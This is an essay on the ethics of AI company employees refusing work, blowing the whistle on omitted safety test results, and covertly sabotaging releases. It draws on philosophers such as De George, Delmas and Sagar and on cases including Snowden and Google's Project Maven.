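The industry's best-known successful refusal led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Silbermann, Google's role stayed quiet for six months until worried employees searched internal files and code. In 2018 thousands of workers protested (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, 2026) and several resigned (Fortune, 2026). Google then decided not to renew the contract.

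The protest changed what Google did but didn't end Maven, which the Pentagon has reportedly used for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. On Kutz's view, it matters that the Google workers avoided taking part in that. Someone judging by results would say they delayed the work and moved it elsewhere.

A similar dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic refused to allow surveillance of US citizens or lethal strikes without human involvement. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their executives to keep refusing the same demands. Nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google had signed when The Decoder reported on it, and close to 900 people had signed by March, according to Fortune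 (2026). More than 100 Google AI staff wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. A coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union asked Google, Amazon and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's demands and to tell workers about contracts with immigration and border agencies.

Some employees also backed Anthropic in a court filing, in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

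The letters asked executives to refuse, which is different from the signatories refusing to work. Executives can ignore a letter more easily than several hundred people who have stopped working on a product. Google agreed that spring to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, although more than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal (Fortune, 2026). Unlike in 2018, Google now wants this business. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* describes how the company has been rebuilding its military work and competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence contracts.

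Staff at Google DeepMind in London have been trying to organise for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and for an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries. Computer Weekly reports that staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant.

In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition. The voters were already union members, though headlines called it a vote to unionise, and Google said that no such vote had taken place. Later that month Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

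Those talks left staff feeling that Google had not taken them seriously. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the employees were still waiting to vote at the start of December, and organisers still wanted a right to refuse work on ethical grounds.

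Even if the unions win, Google may not have to bargain over military contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits union influence to matters such as working conditions. A right to refuse a particular task is arguably a working condition, so it may be a more realistic demand than a veto over the company's customers.

### Coxon, Robinson and the advice to quit

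Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed a less careful company would get there first if they slowed down. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

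He also made a public appeal to researchers at the labs. He asked whether they were prepared to launch advanced training runs without fully understanding the resulting systems, and urged them to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

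David Robinson, whose job at OpenAI was similar to the evaluator's, left the following month. He led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. In an essay for The Atlantic, he conceded that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché" and wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He blamed the company's culture more than any particular rule. Financial Express reports that he wants frontier developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and layers of backup. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

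Some executives think an employee with a moral objection to her work should always leave. Silbermann attributes this view to Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, among others. On this view, no one has to do work she thinks immoral, because she can find an employer whose work she approves of. The view has some force, because an employee who takes a salary but refuses to do the job is asking her employer to pay for work she won't do, and her colleagues may have to do it instead.

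Silbermann replies that workers often struggle to find another job, which is less true of leading AI researchers. She also replies that workers can't escape a practice they object to by changing employers if the whole industry does it, which applies better to these researchers. Coxon had worked at two frontier developers and judged both irresponsible. A researcher with his views might have to leave the field and possibly give up unvested equity.

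The advice to quit also assumes that a dissenter only wants to avoid complicity. If she wants to make the technology safer, she has to consider what she loses by leaving. She can no longer see test results, and the field changes every few months, so her knowledge soon goes out of date. She can't refuse to sign the next report, and the company may give her job to someone who will sign it. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most active critics.

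Senior staff, at least at some companies, can speak out without resigning. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff believed AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals (Nolan quotes both). Both men kept their jobs and their access to information when they spoke.

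The argument for staying can become an excuse, though. An employee who says she must stay because her replacement would be worse is making much the same argument that Coxon rejected when Anthropic made it about its competitors. That argument could justify staying through almost anything. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand what she will use her influence for and what would make her leave. If she has objected to three misleading reports and the company has published them all unchanged, she probably has less influence than she thought.

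Leaving can also achieve things that staying can't. Breese reports that Liguori's challenge helped force Google to reverse its position on silencing former staff. People tend to believe someone who resigns because she has given something up, though she can resign only once.

### What the law protects

The law gives employees no general right to refuse work that troubles their conscience. It protects some reasons for refusing more than others, and these protections vary widely between countries.

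US federal law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would impose a substantial burden on the business, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Courts have sometimes protected surprising objections. *Can workers refuse to use AI on religious grounds?* (O'Halloran, 2026) discusses a 2015 case in which a federal jury in West Virginia awarded $150,000 to a coal worker who refused to use a biometric hand scanner because he feared it would give him the "mark of the beast". *AI adoption meets its first conscientious objector* (van der Luit-Drummond, 2026) reports that a software engineer won a religious exemption from using AI tools at work in June 2026.

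That exemption would not help most dissenters at AI companies, who have no objection to using AI and worry about how their employer builds it. Most of their reasons are not religious either. O'Halloran, an Australian employment lawyer, writes that in his country a purely personal conviction that AI is wrong probably wouldn't be protected as a religious belief. An employer can also more easily refuse an exemption when the disputed tool is central to the job, he adds, and AI is central to the job of anyone who builds it.

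California's Labor Code offers the evaluator a narrower protection that doesn't depend on religion. It forbids employers to retaliate against workers for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. Her refusal may be protected if signing the report would mean making a false statement that SB 53 prohibits, but probably not if the report is merely careless.

British law is more generous to secular convictions, because the Equality Act 2010 covers philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that such a belief must be genuine, serious, coherent, about a weighty part of human life, worthy of respect in a democratic society, and more than an opinion based on the information currently available. In August 2026 the appeal tribunal upheld a ruling that the University of Bristol had wrongfully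 dismissed an academic, David Miller, for his anti-Zionist beliefs (Prinsley, 2026, *Ruling that David Miller was wrongfully dismissed by University of Bristol*). It did not give such beliefs blanket protection (The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal rules professor’s anti-Zionist beliefs are legally protected*).

The view that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone looks like an opinion that *Grainger* excludes, since new evidence could change it. But Nicholson himself won protection for a belief about climate change, which also depends on evidence, partly because he thought it gave him a moral duty to live differently. An AI engineer might have a stronger case relying on a belief that nobody should knowingly help to put the public in grave danger.

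The DeepMind engineer who says Google dismissed them for criticising its military work has brought a case that could test a similar belief. The engineer is claiming unfair dismissal, belief discrimination and whistleblowing detriment, Computer Weekly reports. The belief is that no one should be complicit in war crimes, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), a statement by Foxglove, the campaign group supporting the claim. But the dispute is mainly about emails and fliers, one of which read "Is your paycheck worth this?", according to NDTV. A win would help employees who voice such a belief at work, but not necessarily those who refuse a task because of it.

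### Refusing openly and working badly on purpose

An employee who openly refuses to take part tells her manager which work she will not do. The manager can argue with her, change the project, give the task to someone else or dismiss her. If she has misunderstood the project, a colleague can correct her.

An employee who pretends to do the work but deliberately does it badly takes all those choices away from the company. She also keeps the pay and trust that go with work she isn't doing. The case for conscientious refusal gives her little support, because it covers withdrawing her own contribution, and she is instead using her position to keep other people's work from succeeding. Only an argument for covert sabotage could justify that.

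Conscientious evasion lies somewhere between these cases. An evaluator who invents a scheduling conflict to avoid signing a report deceives her manager about her reasons, but the manager still knows that she hasn't signed and can ask someone else. If she instead signs a report that she has deliberately written badly, her manager thinks the job is done. A "research strike" is open refusal if DeepMind staff announce that they have stopped improving Gemini, but it is deception if they stay at their desks and let managers believe they are trying their best.

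In safety work, secretly doing a job badly can also cause the harm the employee fears. If the evaluator runs careless tests because she opposes the launch, the company may release the model with a dangerous ability that nobody has found, and everyone who relies on her report will believe she tested the model carefully.

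## Disclosing danger as a duty of insiders

An evaluator who tests a model carefully might find that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. If she refuses to sign a misleading safety report, she avoids taking part in the wrongdoing, but the public still doesn't know about the danger. Her company won't tell them, and outsiders would struggle to find out. Many writers on whistleblowing think that someone in her position is permitted to disclose the danger and is sometimes obliged to.

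Most of them also think that disclosure needs a justification, especially disclosure to the public. Boot distinguishes between reports made inside an organisation, to the proper authorities and to the media, and thinks the last raise the most ethical questions. Asking what would justify them implies that they are at least "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that something counts against them even when better reasons favour them. The evaluator promised to keep the company's secrets, her colleagues rely on her discretion, and she could seriously damage the company over a misunderstanding.

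### De George's five criteria

The standard test for when an employee should go public comes from Richard De George, an American business ethicist. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, from a course for engineers, lists his five criteria:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior, made her objection clear, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
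3. She has used the organisation's other internal procedures, as far as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good reason to believe that revealing the threat will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

De George holds that an employee who meets the first three criteria may go public, but has a duty to do so only if she also has convincing evidence and a good chance of preventing the harm. He doesn't ask anyone to wreck her career over an accusation that she can't prove or that will change nothing. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes an engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger, who instead hold that the conditions that permit whistleblowing also make it obligatory.

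Suppose the evaluator has told her manager about the missing result and used the internal channel, and the company is still selling the model. If the danger is as serious as she thinks, De George would let her go public, but it is less clear whether she must. She has good evidence, because her test records show what the model produced and anyone can see that the published report leaves it out. To have a duty to disclose, she also needs to expect that disclosure would work. It might work if the company could withdraw the model or block the dangerous answers, but probably not if a rival already sold a model with the same ability.

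The size of the harm affects how much an insider has to sacrifice. De George, quoted in Bellaby's *The ethics of whistleblowing* (2017), finds it plausible that we must "prevent great harm to a great many others, even at considerable expense to ourselves". Bellaby, who writes about intelligence officers, is stricter than most. He argues that officers who witness unjustified harm and say nothing can deserve blame and even punishment. If disclosure would require too great a sacrifice, he thinks an officer no longer has a duty to disclose but still has the right to.

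The personal consequences of whistleblowing are often severe. C. Fred Alford, whom *Whistle-blowing and morality* also quotes, notes that most whistleblowers who get fired lose their homes. A senior AI researcher with savings and several job offers can less easily argue that disclosure demands too great a sacrifice.

### Davis on complicity

Michael Davis, an American philosopher, argues in a 1996 paper that De George's criteria fit real whistleblowers badly. He describes three mismatches, which he calls paradoxes. De George bases the duty to blow the whistle on our duty to help strangers, but we usually think that duty applies only when helping takes little sacrifice, and whistleblowers can lose their careers. De George also requires serious harm, but many whistleblowers expose lies that injure nobody. Finally, De George makes the duty depend on a good chance of preventing harm, but whistleblowers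 often speak too late to prevent it.

Davis's example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly had argued against the launch in January 1986. He testified to a presidential commission only after the seven astronauts aboard had died, so his testimony could not save them. Davis thinks Boisjoly was still right to testify, and wants a theory that explains why.

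He answers that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", as quoted by Oxford University Press. On this view, an employee who belongs to the organisation voluntarily must disclose what she has learned through her work if that work will contribute to serious moral wrongdoing unless she speaks. Her belief about the wrongdoing must be well founded and true. She doesn't need to show that disclosure will prevent anything, because taking part in a wrong is bad in itself.

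The evaluator seems to meet these conditions. Her other tests appear in the safety report and make it more credible, so as long as she keeps quiet, her honest work helps mislead customers and officials. Davis would therefore require her to disclose the omission even if it were too late to stop people misusing the model. But if her managers left the result out because the test was faulty, she may not be complicit in any serious wrong, in which case she would have no duty to disclose it.

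Davis's view is harder to defend when someone knows about a danger but had no part in it. Suppose an engineer who works on billing software finds a memo about the missing result. His work contributes nothing to the misleading report, so Davis gives him no duty to disclose what he found. De George might, since the engineer could still prevent the harm. De George's answer seems better when many lives may depend on the disclosure. De George's defenders also reply that Davis misreads both the criteria and the cases. But an employee can have both duties, one because she can help and another because she is involved.

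Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, add that disclosure is morally required when only the potential whistleblower has the information. This gives the evaluator a strong reason to act if she ran the test alone. But being the only one who knows can't be the only source of the duty. If six colleagues saw the result, it would be strange to conclude that none of them had to do anything.

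### When disclosure breaks the law

A report to California's Attorney General may be lawful, but a leak to a newspaper may not be. Most philosophers who have studied illegal disclosure write about government secrets.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) rejects three common explanations of what is wrong with leaking classified documents. The first is that the leaker breaks a promise. Delmas replies that the force of a promise depends partly on its content, and a gangster who promises to keep quiet about a murder isn't bound by it. The second is that the leaker is disloyal, but people can leak out of love for their country. The third is that leaks cause harm. Delmas accepts that leaks can endanger people, but points out that governments often exaggerate the danger and that leakers can edit what they release.

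Her own answer is that leaking is a kind of vigilantism. In a democracy, citizens decide together who holds which powers, including the power to keep secrets. A leaker crosses those boundaries on her own authority in order to challenge how the state uses its power. Delmas thinks three conditions can justify this:

- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a programme that the public ought to know about and debate.
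- The leaker has tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless she has reason to think they would be useless.
- She takes serious care to limit the harm, for instance by editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them.

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, leaked more than 750,000 documents to the website WikiLeaks. Delmas thinks Manning met the first condition, because the files informed the public about serious misconduct in Iraq and Afghanistan. Manning had also told a superior about one case of possible torture and been told to "drop it". But Manning and WikiLeaks did not edit the diplomatic cables carefully enough to protect people named in them. Delmas thinks this weakens the justification for the leak but does not necessarily defeat it.

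If Delmas is right about what makes leaking wrong, the evaluator has less to justify than Manning did, because voters never decided what an AI company may keep secret. The evaluator would still have broken a promise and possibly the law, and would still have to avoid causing harm.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar is stricter. According to Noden (2016), in *Politics*, he thinks a leak must "concern an abuse of public authority", rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not threaten public safety disproportionately. The leaker must also use the least drastic means of drawing attention to the abuse, and must give her name.

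Sagar worries that leakers are unelected and may misjudge the consequences of disclosure. Yet *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz's review of his book, explains that he considers leakers and the press better than courts or Congress at uncovering questionable secret programmes. He therefore has to rely on leakers despite distrusting their authority and judgement.

His worry about judgement applies to the evaluator, who doesn't know why her result is missing. Kumar and Santoro reply that everyone acts on incomplete information, and that if this ruled out disclosure, nobody could ever blow the whistle. Someone with evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can have good enough reason to disclose it. The evaluator can also ask her managers for an explanation. If they refuse, they can't fairly complain later that she lacked context.

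### Honest disclosure and mixed motives

Kumar and Santoro place three constraints on what a whistleblower communicates. She should be as informative as possible for her audience, disclose nothing she knows to be false, and disclose nothing for which she lacks adequate evidence. They therefore require evidence for whistleblowing to be permissible, while De George requires it only for whistleblowing to be a duty. Their view seems safer here, because an employee who lacks evidence that would persuade a fair-minded person can ruin reputations by accusing her company of endangering the public, and can make it harder for the next whistleblower to be heard.

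The evaluator could satisfy all three constraints by saying that her test found a dangerous ability, that the report leaves it out, and that she doesn't know why. Claiming that managers hid the result to protect the launch date would go beyond her evidence. What counts as informative also depends on the audience, since a regulator's specialists may need technical details that newspaper readers do not.

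Kumar and Santoro also require the disclosure to concern the public interest and the whistleblower to have the right kind of intent. Because motives are hard to see, they propose a "harm test": she should expect to risk more personal harm than she stands to gain. She may also have selfish motives if she still expects to lose overall. They concede that passing the test isn't enough to justify a disclosure. The test also gives odd results for AI staff. A researcher who expects a rival company to hire her at higher pay after she speaks out would fail it, even if she would have spoken out had it meant losing everything.

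### The case for and against anonymity

Sagar thinks leakers should give their names because people disagree about how far public authority extends. A leaker who comes forward lets the public, and perhaps a jury, examine why she did it. An anonymous leaker with a grudge could manipulate opinion, for example by releasing a damaging memo and holding back the one that explains it.

Kumar and Santoro answer that a potential whistleblower with no legal protection may have to choose between leaking anonymously and staying silent. They think the anonymous leak is better if it serves the public interest and comes with proper evidence. They also cite the philosopher Frederick Elliston, who argues that others can check whether an accusation is true without knowing who made it.

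Delmas defends anonymity too, because whistleblowers face such severe consequences. She mentions activists who broke into an FBI office and took files that revealed the bureau's spying on dissidents. They hid their identities for 40 years. "Deep Throat", the FBI source who helped the Washington Post report on the Watergate scandal, hid his for more than 30.

The defence of anonymity is stronger when the evaluator leaks documents than when she vouches for her own test. If she leaks a memo in which managers agree to drop the result, a journalist can try to confirm that it is genuine. But if she says anonymously that her test was sound, readers have little basis for judging the claim, because they would want to know who ran the test, what she was qualified to judge and how she would answer the company's criticisms. Anonymity would also not protect her for long if only four people had seen the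 result.

### Whether Snowden committed civil disobedience

Edward Snowden was working for a contractor to the US National Security Agency when he leaked the agency's surveillance files in 2013. He left Hawaii for Hong Kong before the first stories appeared and identified himself publicly after they did. The US government charged him under the Espionage Act and cancelled his passport. Russia gave him asylum, and he has never stood trial.

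*Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance* (Scheuerman, 2014) argues that Edward Snowden's disclosures were civil disobedience. Snowden broke secrecy rules to protest against a different policy, mass surveillance, and he wanted the public to debate it. He appealed to the US Constitution and international human rights law, so he was defending fundamental laws rather than rejecting law. He also gave up a comfortable life and a job that reportedly paid $200,000 a year, and said he had checked that each document he disclosed was in the public interest.

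Snowden's flight is the hardest fact for Scheuerman to explain, because people who commit civil disobedience traditionally accept their punishment. Scheuerman argues that they don't have to, because a protester who takes part in a secret, arbitrary or unduly brutal trial risks helping the state attack the rule of law.

Brownlee (2016), in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, agrees with William Scheuerman that Snowden's acts were civil disobedience, but thinks Rawls's definition doesn't support that conclusion because Snowden gave no fair notice and was unwilling to accept the legal consequences. She argues that whether he would have had a fair trial is irrelevant to that definition. She defines civil disobedience more broadly, as a constrained and conscientious breach of law that communicates opposition to a law or policy and a desire for lasting change. She thinks Snowden meets this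 definition because he named himself, tried to explain his reasons and risked punishment. Even so, she wrote in a post for a publisher's blog that facing the legal consequences would confirm that his acts were civil disobedience.

In her 2015 paper, Delmas compares leaks to civil disobedience because both can inform citizens and correct a government's failings. She also argues that a leak can be justified even if the leaker acts in secret and evades punishment. By the standard of her later work, including *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Snowden's secret copying and flight both count against calling his disobedience civil. She objects to stretching the word "civil" to cover every lawbreaker we admire, because this suggests that uncivil acts can never be right. She would rather admit that an act was uncivil and argue that it was justified.

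Delmas seems right about the label, because Snowden's copying depended on deceiving his employer, which is very different from a sit-in. But all three philosophers defend what he did, so the label doesn't settle whether someone else may do the same. Their reasons matter more. Scheuerman excuses Snowden from standing trial because of the kind of trial he expected. An evaluator whose company merely sued her for breaking a confidentiality agreement could not use that excuse to flee abroad.

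Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, avoid the problem by treating whistleblowing and civil disobedience as different acts. Unlike a civil disobedient, they write, a whistleblower may stay anonymous and wants an investigation rather than an end to the duty of secrecy. This fits the evaluator well, since she does not object to confidentiality agreements in general and would be satisfied if someone competent looked into the missing result.

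### Where the criteria fit AI staff badly

De George asks whether a product *will* do serious harm, but most AI staff who fear a catastrophe are warning of one that might happen. An engineer who knows that a car's fuel tank ruptures in crash tests can be fairly sure the car will kill some drivers, but a researcher who thinks a future model has a 10% chance of escaping human control can't say that it will harm anyone.

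De George's first criterion would be more useful if it covered serious risks as well as harms that are certain. A 10% chance of killing thousands of people is surely serious enough to report. Definitions of whistleblowing already allow for this to some extent. Slavkovik and colleagues quote one by Peter Jubb, an accounting scholar, that includes wrongdoing that is only "suspected or anticipated".

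A broader criterion would still leave the researcher with little to disclose. People have already heard that AI might kill everyone, and the company isn't keeping her prediction secret. The evaluator, however, knows that a model now on sale gave dangerous help in a test and that the published report doesn't mention it. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for specific facts that a company has hidden. A researcher who has only a forecast could publish her argument, or resign and explain why, without leaking anything.

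*Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2015) quotes Sagar as accepting leaks that expose an abuse of authority "understood as the violation of law". This standard is another difficulty for the evaluator, whose company may have broken no law if it honestly distrusted her test. Delmas's first condition is easier to meet, since it covers lawful programmes that the public ought to debate. Delmas notes that two federal judges disagreed about whether the NSA's surveillance was legal, and thinks the case for Snowden's leaks holds either way.

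Sagar's requirement is useful because it gives the public a standard for judging the leaker other than her own conscience. Without it, any employee who disliked a lawful project could claim a right to expose it. But legislators have had little time to regulate frontier AI, so a grave danger can easily be legal. A company's own promises could provide another standard. If it has publicly promised to report dangerous test results, the evaluator can show that it broke that promise, and people can judge her accusation without sharing her moral views.

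The evidence may be the biggest problem. De George wants evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, but most reasonable people can't tell whether a set of answers about pathogens would help a novice. To judge that, an observer would need to know both biology and how evaluators test AI models. Some people with that knowledge work for the developers and aren't impartial. Others may disagree about how much the test shows.

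The evaluator could find out whether her evidence is convincing by showing it to an outside expert. If the company forbids that, she would have to disclose the result to learn whether she was justified in disclosing it. She can partly avoid this by asking colleagues who had no role in the launch to look for mistakes in her test. If they find none and a manager can't explain the omission, she has better grounds for taking the result to someone outside. If the colleagues disagree among themselves, she should say so when she reports the result.

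## Acting in secret

Disclosing a danger helps only if somebody acts in time. Suppose the evaluator has told her manager, the Attorney General and finally a newspaper about her missing test result, and the company is now about to release a stronger model with the same problem. If she refuses to work on it, a colleague will take her place. She could instead secretly sabotage the project, delaying the release by several months without anyone finding out why.

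The best argument for secrecy is that some acts fail if the wrong people know about them. Candice Delmas makes this argument in "Uncivil Disobedience", her chapter in Melissa Schwartzberg's *Protest and Dissent* (2020). One of her examples is the Sanctuary movement, whose members shelter migrants without legal permission to stay and secretly help some of them reach Canada. If the members announced their plans, the authorities could stop them, and the migrants would be in more danger. Sanctuary workers want to help particular people, and they can do that without persuading the public.

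Delmas points out that people break the law for many purposes other than persuasion, such as protecting someone or stopping a wrong that is already under way. An employee who sabotages a dangerous release could say that she is doing both. Thousands of people might die if the release goes ahead. From her point of view, a philosopher who insists that she act openly is telling her to fail, because announcing the sabotage would only show the company what to repair.

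### Delmas on uncivil disobedience

Delmas counts principled lawbreaking as uncivil if it is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. The category therefore includes very different acts, and knowing that an act was uncivil helps little in judging whether it was right. The Russian band Pussy Riot protested openly against Vladimir Putin in a Moscow cathedral, but the protest was uncivil because it was offensive. Sanctuary workers offend hardly anyone they meet, but their work counts as uncivil because they do it covertly.

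Covert sabotage has at least two of these features, since the saboteur hides her actions and intends to escape punishment. A secret go-slow at a private company would usually fall outside the category because it breaks a contract rather than a law, but it raises many of the same moral questions.

Philosophers who believe in a moral duty to obey the law usually derive it from some deeper duty. Delmas argues that four of these deeper duties can each also require people to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. The four are the duties to support justice, to treat others fairly, to rescue people in peril, and to meet the obligations of belonging to a political community.

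Christopher Wellman uses the duty to rescue, which philosophers call the Samaritan duty, to explain why we should obey the law. He argues that the state saves everyone from the dangers of lawlessness, and that each of us contributes by obeying. Delmas replies that where the law forbids people to help migrants, the same duty can require them to break it covertly. An AI employee could adapt this argument. If she should obey the law because it keeps people safe, she has less reason to obey when doing so leaves them exposed to a catastrophe. But a Sanctuary worker helping migrants can see who is in danger and knows what would help, while the AI employee may have to guess at both.

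Delmas's argument from fairness is harder for a saboteur to use. Delmas thinks that people who willingly comply with a system that wrongly benefits them and exploits others commit much the same wrong as free riders. A researcher who earns a fortune from a technology that endangers strangers may well be in that position. But she could stop profiting by resigning, and if she stays to sabotage the work, she keeps drawing her salary.

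Delmas doesn't defend every uncivil act. She thinks people who resist must respect three basic interests of others, in their goals as well as their methods:

- their interest in life and bodily integrity
- their interest in choosing the values that shape their lives
- their interest in a stable, secure system of rights

They also need worthy ends and proportionate means. An effective tactic can still be wrong, and Delmas gives the violence of the Ku Klux Klan as an example. Amna Akbar, another contributor to Schwartzberg's volume, thinks the limit about stable rights is too strict, because existing rights can help keep racial inequality in place.

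Delmas also denies that anyone has a moral right to violent and harmful uncivil disobedience, although she thinks some of it is justifiable. Defenders of civil disobedience often claim that protesters have a right not to be punished, even when their cause is bad. On her view, a saboteur who causes harm can't claim that right and has to show that the particular act was justified. Delmas says her own defence of uncivil disobedience is too general to settle particular cases.

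Preventing mass death is a worthy end, but it is harder to show that the sabotage is proportionate, because that depends on how much it reduces the danger. If a three-month delay at one company lets a less careful rival release a similar model first, the saboteur has done damage and perhaps made nobody safer. She would also have to be confident that the damage itself put no one at risk.

Some of Delmas's arguments fit leaks much better than sabotage. She concedes that people who leak state secrets act "unilaterally and irreversibly", whereas civil disobedients can only ask the majority to reconsider. But a leak gives voters information they can use to hold the government to account. Sabotage that stays secret changes what happens without giving voters anything to discuss.

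### Disobedience that aims to end a practice

Edyvane and Kulenovic's *Disruptive Disobedience* offers a theory designed for covert acts. They agree with Rawls that the usual conditions on civil disobedience follow from its purpose. But someone whose purpose is to make an unjust practice unworkable, rather than to appeal to the majority, doesn't need an audience. Edyvane and Kulenovic think secrecy, anonymity and escaping punishment are legitimate if they help her disrupt the practice.

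That explains why she might hide, but not why she may break the law at all. Edyvane and Kulenovic accept that a democracy can't function unless citizens put up with some laws they voted against, so they need a special reason to suspend this rule. Their reason is that some practices exclude citizens by denying them equal access to things they need to be full citizens, such as water, education, health services or public buildings. On their view, covertly disrupting such a practice corrects a failure of democracy.

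The obvious objection to acting in secret is that citizens of a democracy can vote, campaign and protest in public. Edyvane and Kulenovic answer it with the political theorist Judith Shklar's distinction between status and standing. People have *status* when the law gives them rights, but they have *standing* only when they can use those rights and other people take them seriously. After Reconstruction, Black men in the American South had a legal right to vote, but poll taxes and literacy tests stopped most of them from using it. In 1957 Elizabeth Eckford had a legal right to attend Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, but a mob kept her out.

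When people without standing protest in public, others tend to see them as a nuisance and ignore or punish them. Telling them to speak up is not much use if nobody will listen. Edyvane and Kulenovic think covert disruption is a reasonable response for people in that position.

### Aaron Swartz and the attack on PayPal

Edyvane and Kulenovic test their theory on Aaron Swartz, an American internet activist. Without permission, he downloaded more than 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. In 2008 he had published a manifesto urging people with access to such libraries to share their contents. Police arrested him in January 2011, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. He died by suicide in January 2013. His lawyers denied that he had planned to share the articles, but Edyvane and Kulenovic presume that he did plan to.

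They think his conduct may count as justified disruptive disobedience. He wanted to stop private companies from charging people to read research that the public has largely paid for. His plan also needed secrecy, because it would have worked only if thousands of people had shared the articles without getting caught.

The claim that a paywall excludes people from citizenship is doubtful. Edyvane and Kulenovic admit that it depends on a controversial view of what citizens need. But they say the same of earlier campaigns against segregated schools and nuclear weapons, and they leave the final judgment on such views to the public.

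Swartz also had full access to JSTOR, so he was not a victim of the practice. They reply that people have often broken the law on behalf of others, as white students did when they joined the Freedom Rides against segregated buses. They add that Swartz, like most citizens, had little influence over copyright law, because special interests had kept the issue out of democratic debate.

The hardest objection is that Swartz had plenty of standing. He was well known and relatively privileged, and he later helped lead a successful, lawful campaign against the Stop Online Piracy Act. Edyvane and Kulenovic answer that a democracy always offers another election or court case, so nobody could ever be justified in breaking the law if they had to try every lawful option first. They conclude that the aim of challenging exclusion can justify covert disruption even when the disruption is not a last resort.

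This answer makes their theory much more permissive than it first appears. They began by defending secrecy for people who can't make themselves heard, but Swartz could make himself heard. If someone with standing may act covertly for people without it, then being able to protest in public is no longer much of a reason against acting in secret.

Edyvane and Kulenovic are stricter with hackers from the collective Anonymous, who attacked PayPal's website after the company stopped serving WikiLeaks. The hackers wanted to punish PayPal rather than end an exclusionary practice. They also didn't need secrecy, since they could have held a sit-in at PayPal's headquarters or called for a boycott. Edyvane and Kulenovic don't accept fear of prison as an excuse for the secrecy of the hackers or Swartz, because all of them could have protested publicly at little or no legal risk.

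### Whether AI staff lack a voice

Leading AI researchers have more standing than almost any other employees. Companies compete to hire them and newspapers quote them, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed. Contractors and junior employees whose visas depend on their jobs have far less power, but they can often still take evidence to a regulator. Like the hackers who attacked PayPal, most AI staff could protest openly without going to prison, although they might lose their jobs. If exclusion justifies sabotage by AI staff, it must therefore be the exclusion of other people.

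An employee could most plausibly claim to act for people outside the company who could die in a catastrophe and have no say in whether the company takes the risk. Many of them live in other countries and can't vote for the legislators who regulate the company. Edyvane and Kulenovic similarly think Swartz could act for people without access to JSTOR.

These outsiders have a serious complaint, but it is not quite the kind that Edyvane and Kulenovic describe, which concerns practices that keep some citizens from things that others have. A catastrophic risk falls on everyone, including the executives who take it. American voters also have some say, since California has passed a law on frontier AI and they can demand a stricter one.

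A bigger problem is that sabotage gives outsiders no say. If Swartz had shared the articles, people blocked by the paywall could have read them. But when an employee secretly delays a model, the public still knows nothing about it and the company still decides when to release it. She has also overruled any outsiders who would have accepted the risk, perhaps because they hope AI will find a treatment for their illness. If the wrong is that a handful of people are deciding for everybody, she has become one of them, and a leak would do more to correct that wrong.

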